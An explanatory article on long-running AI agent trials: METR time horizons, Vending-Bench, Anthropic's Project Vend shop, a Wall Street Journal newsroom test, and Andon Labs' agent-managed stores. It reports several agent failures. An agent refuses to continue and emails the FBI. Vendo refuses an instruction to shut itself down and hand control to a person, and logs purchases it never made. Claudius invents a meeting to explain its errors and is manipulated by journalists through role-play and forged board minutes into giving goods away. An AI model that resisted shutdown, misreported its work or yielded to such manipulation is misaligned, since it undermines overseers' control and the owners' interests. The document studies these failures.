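# Field trials of AI agents on extended real-world work

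## Field trials, benchmarks and what benchmark scores led people to expect

In a field trial, an AI agent does real work for days, weeks or months, and the results are recorded. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop. It uses tools such as a web browser or an email account, takes in the result, and chooses its own next step. The software around the model, called its scaffold, includes the prompts, the tools, the memory and any other agents it works with. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window. An agent that works for a month produces far more text than the window holds, so it has to keep notes and consult them.

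In a field trial, an agent does real work with real people, and its actions have real consequences. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, run the same way for every model, so it is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare. Field trials are slow and hard to repeat, but they expose an agent to customers who haggle and to jobs with no written definition of success.

A trial can test whether an agent does a job alone, or whether a person works better with AI help than without it. To study agents working alone, most researchers run a deployment study, in which they set one system to work and observe it without a control group. Measuring the benefit to a person takes a comparison, ideally a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decides which tasks or people get the AI. The results can differ. An agent may save its user hours even if it cannot finish the job,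 and an expert may work more slowly with an agent that passes most tests because they have to check everything it produces.

Before the trials of 2025 and 2026 began, people had already formed expectations of what agents could do from benchmark results. Two benchmarks, METR's time horizon and Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, are directly relevant to extended work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

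Researchers at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wanted a measure of ability that would remain useful after models mastered a given test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed human working time as the unit.

METR began by measuring how long tasks take people. It assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One eight-hour task asks for custom graphics-chip code that makes a trading simulator run 30 times faster. METR then paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks while being timed, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. For 21 tasks, METR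 had no usable human time and estimated one.

Next, each AI agent attempted the same tasks, about eight times per task. A program scored every attempt, and the researchers converted each score into success or failure. For tasks that allowed partial credit, they used human performance as the threshold.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fit gives h, the agent's time horizon, and β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so the time horizon is the length of task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

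OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. If β is 0.86, a value chosen for illustration, and the logarithms are natural, the curve gives o3 a 93% chance of success on a five-minute task, 63% on a one-hour task and 22% on an eight-hour task. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues measured similar gaps across models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 95%, the same curve gives o3 a horizon of less than four minutes, although METR considers its data too thin to measure horizons at that level.

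Part of the reason for the gap is that a longer task offers more chances to go wrong. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) models the simplest case, in which the agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute of human work the task contains. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's measured gap is wider, probably because tasks of equal length differ a great deal in how hard they are for a machine. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its horizon, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user with a task of that length usually cannot tell beforehand whether GPT-5 will succeed consistently, fail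 consistently or vary between attempts.

### The trend, the latest figures and their limits

The trend in time horizons attracted more attention than any single score. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. If the trend continued at the same rate, horizons would reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

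Progress then sped up, and METR's tasks began to be too short to measure the strongest models reliably. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days. The suite held 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its tasks. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the model's 80% horizon was about four hours. For the strongest models of late 2026, Naam cites an extrapolation of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers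 organization 80,000 Hours. Todd inferred that figure from a general capability index rather than from timed tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some capabilities and weaker results on work that calls for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

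The trend in time horizons is less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. When *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in those times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some tenfold gains in the horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily beyond that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

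METR cautions that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an agent can run unattended. Agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can do a professional's day of work, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The human times also come from people new to the material. When METR used some of its own internal software fixes as tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. At that ratio, a "two-hour" task could take an insider 7 to 24 minutes.

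Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as limited resources or a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, so the study found no evidence that progress stalls on messy work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents completed research tasks that OpenAI's own staff gave them. In October 2026, the rate was 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March. Despite this rapid improvement, the rates were far below what a 30-hour horizon on METR's benchmark would suggest. The comparison is inexact because OpenAI's tasks and time estimates differ from METR's.

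### Vending-Bench: easy work for a long time

METR's long tasks are hard, but Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built a benchmark from easy work that continues for a long time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent a simulated vending machine and $500, and charges it $2 a day. The agent looks up products, emails wholesalers, places orders and waits some days for delivery. It then instructs a helper agent, which handles the physical tasks, to fill the machine, set the prices and collect the cash.

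Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using web data about real suppliers. A formula calculates each day's sales from price, weekday, season, weather and the variety of goods. Each action moves the clock forward by five minutes to five hours. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or sooner if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The agent sees only the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of its history and has to store anything older in notes or a database.

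The score is the agent's final net worth, which counts cash in hand, cash still in the machine, and unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model ran five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task took the agent's role for five hours through a chat interface and ended with $844.

| | Mean net worth | Worst run | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
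| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than the human player, but its results varied widely. It increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and in its worst run it sold nothing. Of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini, only one ended with more cash than the $500 it began with. Much of the net worth in Sonnet's best run was unsold goods in storage, because the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked from what it had. The human baseline is also weak evidence, because a single run can't show how much people's results would vary. The player did think bankruptcy very unlikely, however often they repeated the task.

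The collapsed runs usually began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and, on the morning of that date, assumed the goods had arrived. The delivery was due later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. Instead of checking again that afternoon, the agent declared the business closed, noticed that it was still being charged the $2 fee, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. It then refused to continue. An o3-mini agent typed its commands as ordinary text, which did nothing, for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier who had already delivered, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

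A larger memory would not have prevented these failures. Backlund and Petersson tested whether full memory was the cause and found that Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context had filled up. Across nine models, the day sales stopped had almost no correlation with the day the context filled up (0.17). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with a larger memory did worse than agents with a smaller one.

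Andon Labs later released a harder version of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, each run now covers a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, and the published score is still an average of five runs. The starting money and the fee are unchanged. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* explains that the score is now the final bank balance, so agents no longer get credit for unsold stock. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy would make roughly $63,000 in the year.

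In the Arena, a competitive version, several agents run one machine each. *AutoVend* (2026) lists it among a growing number of simulated businesses, including online stores and a supermarket. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported an August contest on a simulated San Francisco street. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average balance of $11,182. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. These results cannot be compared with those from 2025, which came from shorter runs without competitors, or with the $63,000 estimate, which assumes a machine with no rivals. Still, an agent that ends a simulated year with more than $10,000 is performing far better than one that reports its own daily fee to the FBI.

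### Which result people took as the forecast

Vending-Bench supported two predictions about a real shop. Claude's mean score suggested that it would earn more than a human novice, while its worst run suggested that one late delivery could make the business fail. Backlund and Petersson stressed the breakdowns and concluded that every model struggled to stay coherent over long runs. Their company, Andon Labs, then moved from simulation to physical machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven in the offices of AI and AI-adjacent companies. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the account of one such shop, describes the trial as a way to find out how the simulated research carries over to the physical world, and treats both success and failure as real possibilities.

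The wider public mostly saw METR's chart, a rising line that does not show collapsed runs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople shared the chart, often with the message that AI might soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR's own announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), was more guarded. It noted that agents at the time could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the measured gains related to real-world impact.

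Specialists who tried to be cautious about the trend underestimated it. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged that forecast much too conservative, even though she did not take the latest measurements literally. After that, forecasters had good reason to expect more from the next model.

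None of this shows whether the line describes work like a shopkeeper's or an office manager's. The popular reading also assumes that a high score on short or simulated tasks carries over to weeks of open-ended work. If so, an agent that can complete a day's programming should be able to keep a small shop in profit, since each decision in a shop is far easier than the programming. A skilled person who hands tasks to such an agent should also finish sooner, as experts predicted when METR polled them before its randomized trial of software developers.

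## Project Vend: Claude runs a shop in Anthropic's offices

Project Vend tested whether an AI agent could run a shop. In spring 2025, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small one in its San Francisco office for about a month, and the agent lost money. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs then rebuilt the shop around newer models, and by the end of the year it was profitable in most weeks. Nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager, so Project Vend is a deployment study.

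Andon Labs came up with the idea. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, its founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund recall wanting to repeat their vending simulation with a physical machine, partly because it sounded fun. They expected a machine in a public place to be vandalized. Anthropic was already a customer for their tests of dangerous capabilities, so they asked it for space. The first shoppers were Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed trying to make the agent misbehave.

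### How the first shop worked

The shop was a small refrigerator with stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. According to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, this phase ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025. The article adds that an employee had brought the refrigerator from home and that nothing was locked. Customers took what they wanted and paid through a phone app.

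According to its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any other input, Claude owned a vending machine and had to make a profit by stocking it with popular products from wholesalers. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The instructions included its starting balance, its email address and the locations of the machine and the storeroom. Claude was warned against ordering much more than would fit, about 10 items per slot in the machine and about 30 of each product in storage. People at Andon Labs would do physical work for an hourly fee and answer questions for free. Anthropic also told Claude that it could sell more than office snacks. Staff called the agent Claudius to distinguish it from ordinary uses of Claude.

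Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace messaging service, and could search the web for products and change prices at the checkout. It also had a tool for keeping notes, including on its cash balance and expected income.

Anthropic staged part of this setup. The email tool could not send real mail and reached only Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also played the wholesalers. According to Vedomosti, Claudius looked for goods online and people placed the orders. The customers, goods and losses were real, but the dealings with suppliers were closer to the simulation than to ordinary trade.

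### Good service at a loss

TIME reported that the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800 over the month. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run an office vending business.

The agent was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two that sold Dutch products. After someone suggested selling special items by advance order, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to the whole office. It refused requests for dangerous goods and for instructions on making harmful substances. According to TIME, one of these requests was for methamphetamine.

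Pricing was Claudius's main weakness. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind for future decisions. The sale would have made a profit of $85 before delivery costs, about two-fifths of what the shop lost in the month. Claudius raised a price in response to demand only once, when it increased the price of a citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out.

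The shop took its largest single loss on tungsten cubes. An employee jokingly asked for a cube of the metal, which is about as dense as gold, and others joined in until the cubes became an office craze. Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost. It bought about 40, which caused the steepest fall in the shop's net worth, and sold most of them below cost. Vedomosti partly blames the designers, because the first version had no inventory system that showed what an item had cost.

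Customers also talked Claudius into discount codes, and other customers then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It gave some goods away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. An employee asked why it offered a 25% discount to Anthropic staff when they made up 99% of its customers. The discount lowered prices for nearly everyone, so an item that cost $3 and was priced at $4 would earn nothing. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

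For a time, Claude also told customers to send payments to a Venmo account that did not exist. The shop relied on Venmo, a payment app, so the mistake affected the essential task of collecting payment.

Claudius lost money steadily to people who asked for favours. People had drawn two forecasts from Vending-Bench, that an agent would outperform a novice or that it would collapse for good over a late delivery, and neither fitted this result. The simulation contained no people asking for favours, because a formula produced its sales. The Latent Space interview describes real humans as "out of distribution" for simulated agents, meaning that they act in ways the simulation never generated.

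### The episode of 31 March

One incident did resemble the breakdowns in the simulation. On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home in *The Simpsons*, to sign its contract with Andon Labs.

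The next morning Claudius told customers it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. TIME quotes a message in which it said it was standing at the machine and would stay until 10:30. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes or carry a parcel, Claudius wrote a series of emails to Anthropic's security team.

Claudius used the date, 1 April, to explain why it had believed it was a person. Its notes recorded a meeting with security at which it had supposedly learned that someone had altered it to believe this as an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place, and nobody had planned a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the staff and went back to running the shop.

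Anthropic does not know what set off the episode or how the agent recovered. It notes that the setup misled Claudius in some ways, such as having it talk to people through Slack when its instructions referred to email. But Anthropic does not present this as the cause, and one episode in one run is not enough to establish a cause. The practical damage was small, although Claudius threatened to drop the only people who could fill its shelves. Anthropic worried more about a future in which many businesses depend on similar models, which might go wrong for similar reasons at the same time.

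### Phase two: newer models, better tools and more agents

Anthropic thought most of the ordinary failures could be fixed. In its first report, it attributed many of them to weak prompts and missing tools, and argued that AI middle managers were plausibly on the horizon despite the losses. In phase two, which it described in December 2025, Anthropic rewrote the agent's instructions, extended its tools, and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. It did not train a model specially for shopkeeping or add new defences against manipulation.

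| New tool | What Claudius could do with it |
|---|---|
| Customer records | Keep track of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders |
| Purchase costs in the inventory | See what the shop had paid for an item |
| Web browser | Check prices and delivery terms on suppliers' sites and compare suppliers |
| Payment links | Collect the money before ordering |
| Online forms | Gather feedback |
| Reminders | Return to a task later |

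Two of these tools addressed losses from the first phase. Claudius could now see purchase costs, so it no longer had to guess whether a price covered the cost of a cube. Payment links kept customers from ordering unusual items at the shop's expense. Anthropic still withheld access to a payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a person before each purchase.

The new instructions also required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering a product request. In phase one it had tended to reply at once with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Now it quoted higher prices and longer waits, and both were more realistic. Anthropic ranks this among the most effective changes it made, and compares it to bureaucracy in a human firm, where checklists record the lessons of earlier mistakes.

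A second agent, Clothius, took over custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks. It had tools for putting a customer's image on a product and ordering it. Its best seller was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding, and many of its products made a decent profit. Hats with the shop's own name, Vendings and Stuff, sold very cheaply, and Anthropic could not fully explain why. Clothius even made money on some tungsten cubes. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and engraved the logos itself. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink.

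The business also expanded, with a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in Anthropic's New York and London offices. Across all sites combined, weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the later part of the phase. But Anthropic conceded that the shop could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items.

### The chief executive agent

The most ambitious addition was a manager for Claudius, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash that ran on the same underlying model. Cash could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel they shared. Anthropic hoped that pressure from a manager would stop the indiscriminate discounts.

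Cash wrote like an executive. In one message it praised a day's revenue of $408.75, about double the target, and set a goal of $15,000 for the quarter. Its figure for the amount still needed to reach that goal was off by about $64. Cash also forbade any price with a margin under 50% and required its own approval for every financial decision.

After Cash arrived as chief executive, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. Cash turned down more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which can cost more than discounts. On a $20 item, a 25% discount gives up $5 and a full refund gives up $20, so one extra refund cancels the savings from four avoided discounts. Anthropic published no dollar totals for these concessions, but it suspects that the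 business made money despite Cash.

The two agents were also bad at ending a conversation. Staff sometimes arrived to find that Claudius and Cash had messaged each other all night and ended up congratulating each other about "eternal transcendence". In one exchange, they celebrated nearly 13 hours of work and $527 of revenue as an achievement beyond all existence. Firmer prompts eventually stopped this.

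Anthropic attributes the failure to Cash and Claudius being the same model, which gave them many of the same blind spots. Later work supports this explanation. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of agents building a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups had to form their own teams, some received fixed roles, and some had a CEO agent that assigned work to all the others. The structure made little difference, and the games were poor in every case. The paper also reports that agents built on one model tend to make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. A supervisor adds little if it would have made the same mistake as the worker, although building a game is very different from approving refunds. The Latent Space interview makes the related point that systems of several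 agents can go back to acting like a helpful assistant.

### Contracts, wages and a stolen election

The agents also made legal mistakes in phase two. A product engineer asked whether the shop would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. Cash enthusiastically drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If onions had risen to $1 a pound, for example, the shop would have owed the engineer $140, whereas the engineer would have owed the shop if the price had fallen. This would have been an onion futures contract, which the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans in the US. Neither agent objected, and Cash cancelled the plan only after another employee told it about the law.

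Claudius made a second mistake when an employee reported shoplifting. It first proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, though it had no way of finding out who they were. It then offered the employee $10 an hour to become its security officer. That is well below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. When a colleague pointed this out, it replied that the CEO would have had to approve the offer anyway.

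Few human shopkeepers have heard of the onion law, though a cautious one would probably ask for advice before signing a first derivatives contract, but every employer in California has to know the minimum wage. Neither exchange shows whether the models didn't know the law or knew it and failed to apply it. In both cases the agents backed down as soon as somebody raised the problem, so requiring a legal check before any new type of commitment might have helped, much as the price check did.

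Employees also exploited the agents' credulity. When staff voted on a name for the CEO agent, an employee named Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". Another employee told Claudius, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for it, then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the votes and announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive. The people running the project had to restore Cash as CEO. Other employees tried to buy gold bars below the market price, or persuaded Claudius to end every message with a particular emoji.

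### The Wall Street Journal's newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had largely lost interest in attacking the shop, so the company looked for new people to try. In mid-November it lent Claudius to The Wall Street Journal. *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by the Journal's Joanna Stern, describes three weeks with the agent, first the phase-one version and then the phase-two version.

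The machine was a cabinet with a refrigerator attached and a touch screen for payment. It had no sensors or locks. Stern received the deliveries, filled the shelves and logged the contents. Claudius started with $1,000, researched the items that journalists requested over Slack, and set the prices. In the first version, which ran on Sonnet 3.7, a person had to approve each purchase.

Claudius was strict when only a few colleagues were in the Slack channel. It refused to buy a PlayStation 5 under any conditions, turned down cigarettes because of the age limit and licensing rules, and hesitated over underwear. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, took hours and more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. Claudius then announced a two-hour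 "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All" in which everything would be free.

A colleague, data journalism director Rob Barry, made the free offer permanent. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule did not exist, but Claudius set every price to zero. Around the same time it agreed to buy a PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes", a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. The shop was by then more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom later returned the PlayStation, and the article's headline puts the loss at hundreds of dollars. A person had to approve purchases in this version, so somebody at the newspaper let these orders through, and part of the loss therefore reflects the journalists' wish to see what would happen.

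After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs installed the second version. It ran on Sonnet 4.5, had Seymour Cash as its chief executive, and could place orders of up to $80 on its own. Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected requests for price cuts and special items. Long then produced a document purporting to prove that the business was a public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's employees. It came with forged minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit.

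The agents' response was more revealing than the first week's giveaways, because they detected the deception and worked out the right response before abandoning it. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes appeared to be forged and that someone was attempting fraud. Cash told Claudius to accept no orders until Long got one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record. After more discussion between the two agents, Cash accepted the coup anyway, and everything was free again.

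Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window may have filled up, so that its goals and limits got lost among the accumulated messages. That could be true in a channel with 70 people, but in Andon Labs' own simulation, when the memory filled had almost no relation to when sales stopped, and nobody reported testing the idea in the newsroom. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team behind the project, said the model had fewer guardrails than the public version of Claude. He considered even this performance enormous progress, and said that earlier models would have done far worse.

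### What made the San Francisco shop profitable

The business at Anthropic mostly made money, while the one in the newsroom was giving its stock away within two weeks. Both used Sonnet 4.5 and a CEO agent, so the difference needs explaining.

Anthropic's report doesn't show which changes were responsible for the results, because Anthropic made them together. While the shop was trading, the company replaced the model twice, added tools, rewrote prompts and brought in new agents, and it acknowledges that there was no clean break between the phases. Discounts fell by 80% after Seymour Cash arrived, for example, but better prompts also reduced unwise discounts, and the newer models may have too. The profit figures combine all the sites, so they also include new customers in London and New York.

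Customers in San Francisco also began to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, which Anthropic says helped, though largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Less haggling would make the shop look better run even if Claudius had learned nothing. Anthropic's staff also stepped in when it mattered, over the onions, the wage offer and the stolen election, whereas many of the people watching at the newspaper wanted the agent to fail. Anthropic acknowledges that even in phase two the agents needed a great deal of human support, both to stock the shelves and to get them out of trouble with customers, but it doesn't report how many hours this took.

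The case that the procedures helped is stronger than the case for most of the other changes, because checking costs before quoting a price leads to higher quotes, and the phase-one shop's quotes were too low. The case that the CEO helped is weak, given the refunds. But both judgments come from people who watched the shop, and neither rests on a controlled comparison.

Such a comparison would be easy to design. Anthropic had machines in three cities and could have run the old model with the new tools in one and the new model with the old tools in another, then swapped them. The newspaper's trial came closer because the same journalists used both versions, but the model, the CEO and the power to place orders all changed at once, and Long had a week of practice before using the second version. The trial does make it less likely that the phase-two setup was enough by itself to protect the shop's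 margins, since it should then have lasted longer against the journalists. Ordinary customers and watchful colleagues probably account for some of the profit in San Francisco.

### Helpfulness training as an explanation

Anthropic suspects many of the failures come from how it trains Claude. Developers train an assistant to satisfy the person it is talking to, who in normal use is also the person it works for. A shopkeeper talks to customers but works for the owner, who wants higher prices than they do. Anthropic says the agents made decisions the way a friend who wants to be nice would.

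Much of the record fits this explanation. Claudius's pricing errors mostly favoured the customer. Kevin Troy, a member of Anthropic's team, told TIME that Claudius often gave in to appeals to fairness, such as a customer's complaint that a colleague had received a discount code and they had not. When Cash cut back on discounts, customers got refunds instead. At Anthropic, Claudius refused requests for dangerous goods, which Claude's training does teach it to refuse.

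Other failures don't fit the idea that Claudius was too eager to please. Selling the Irn-Bru would have pleased the customer and made $85, so an agent that only wanted to be helpful should have accepted the offer. The imaginary Venmo account helped nobody. The missing cost data explains the tungsten losses more simply. At the newspaper, Claudius flatly refused to buy a PlayStation and then bought one after sustained pressure, which looks more like a failure to hold a position than too much kindness.

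*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* offers a somewhat different explanation, that models have little practice in judging whom to trust because most of their uses reward them for carrying out instructions. To measure this, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate. The agent could catch the liar by comparing overlapping reports, but it wasn't warned that any source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the newer Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. If this explanation is right, better models should become harder to fool even if their helpfulness doesn't change. But the newsroom required more than spotting a contradiction, since Claudius did spot the forgery there.

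The same research also tested groups in which one agent held the decisive fact and had to persuade the others, and most of the models did badly. An agent that distrusts everyone would reject true information along with forged minutes, so Anthropic argues that adjusting a model's general level of trust would only exchange too much trust for too much distrust, or the reverse.

Generosity also does not seem to be a fixed trait of Claude. In the Latent Space interview, Andon Labs' founders discuss Claude models that lied, avoided paying refunds and fixed prices when they competed in a simulated market. The contrast with Claudius's generosity could come from newer training, the competitive setting or the absence of real people, and no published test separates these. Anthropic has proposed training a model with rewards for sound business decisions. Comparing a version of Claude trained that way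 with an ordinary one, in the same shop with the same customers, would test the helpfulness explanation, but neither report on Project Vend describes such a trial.

### The shop in 2026

Anthropic appears not to have published a third report on the shop. Its next experiment in commerce was Project Deal, which involved 69 employees and as many Claude agents. The latest news of the vending business comes from a June conference interview with Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, reported in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Petersson said that the machine had done so well after six months that it became "a bit boring" and, a year on, doubted that humans could do much better. Petersson's company builds such businesses, and no sales or profit figures accompany this judgment. It is still consistent with the trend in Anthropic's charts, and Andon Labs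 was confident enough to move on to shops and cafés with human staff.

Before the conference, about 25 journalists at Fortune tested a newer Andon Labs agent called Vendo, whose job was to buy supplies for attendees. They tried to break it, as the Journal's reporters had. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana and edible insects. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and presented a request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that too. It also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person.

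Vendo handled the forged letter better than Claudius and Cash had handled forged board minutes six months earlier, but the tests were different. According to Lichtenberg, the journalists mostly asked for things an agent should not buy, and Claudius had refused dangerous goods from the start. Nobody reports that the journalists spent hours haggling over prices, which is what had worn Claudius down.

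Vendo itself struggled with ordinary administration. When dozens of requests arrived at once, it lost track of several. It recorded some items as bought when it had not bought them. It then ordered everything in a rush the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent is very good with a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel.

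## Andon Market and Andon Café: agents that manage human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and Andon Café in Stockholm. An AI agent manages the human staff at each. Neither business had reported a profit by early December. It is unclear how much the agents are responsible for this, because a new shop with a high rent might lose money under any manager, and nobody ran a similar shop with a human manager.

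In a launch post quoted by Blockworks, Andon Labs explained why it moved its models on to a shop: "Running vending machines is too easy for them now." According to Blockworks, the company drew this conclusion from simulations and saw no need to repeat the real-world tests. A shop brings new difficulties, such as employees who turn up late and passers-by who have no reason to come in.

### What Luna controls and what people do for it

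The agent in San Francisco, Luna, runs on Anthropic's Claude. Andon Labs gave it $100,000, internet access and a corporate credit card, and told it to open a store and turn a profit, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026). The German retail news site etailment reports in *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) that Luna also controls the banking, email, bookkeeping, security cameras, purchasing, prices and staff rota. Employees reach it through Slack, and customers use a corded telephone next to the iPad at the till.

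Andon Labs replaces the underlying model whenever a better one comes out, as Petersson explained in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna ran on Claude Opus 4.8 when it recommended dismissing an employee, on Claude Fable 5 later in the summer, and on Claude Fable 5.2 by December. The trial's results therefore come from several models.

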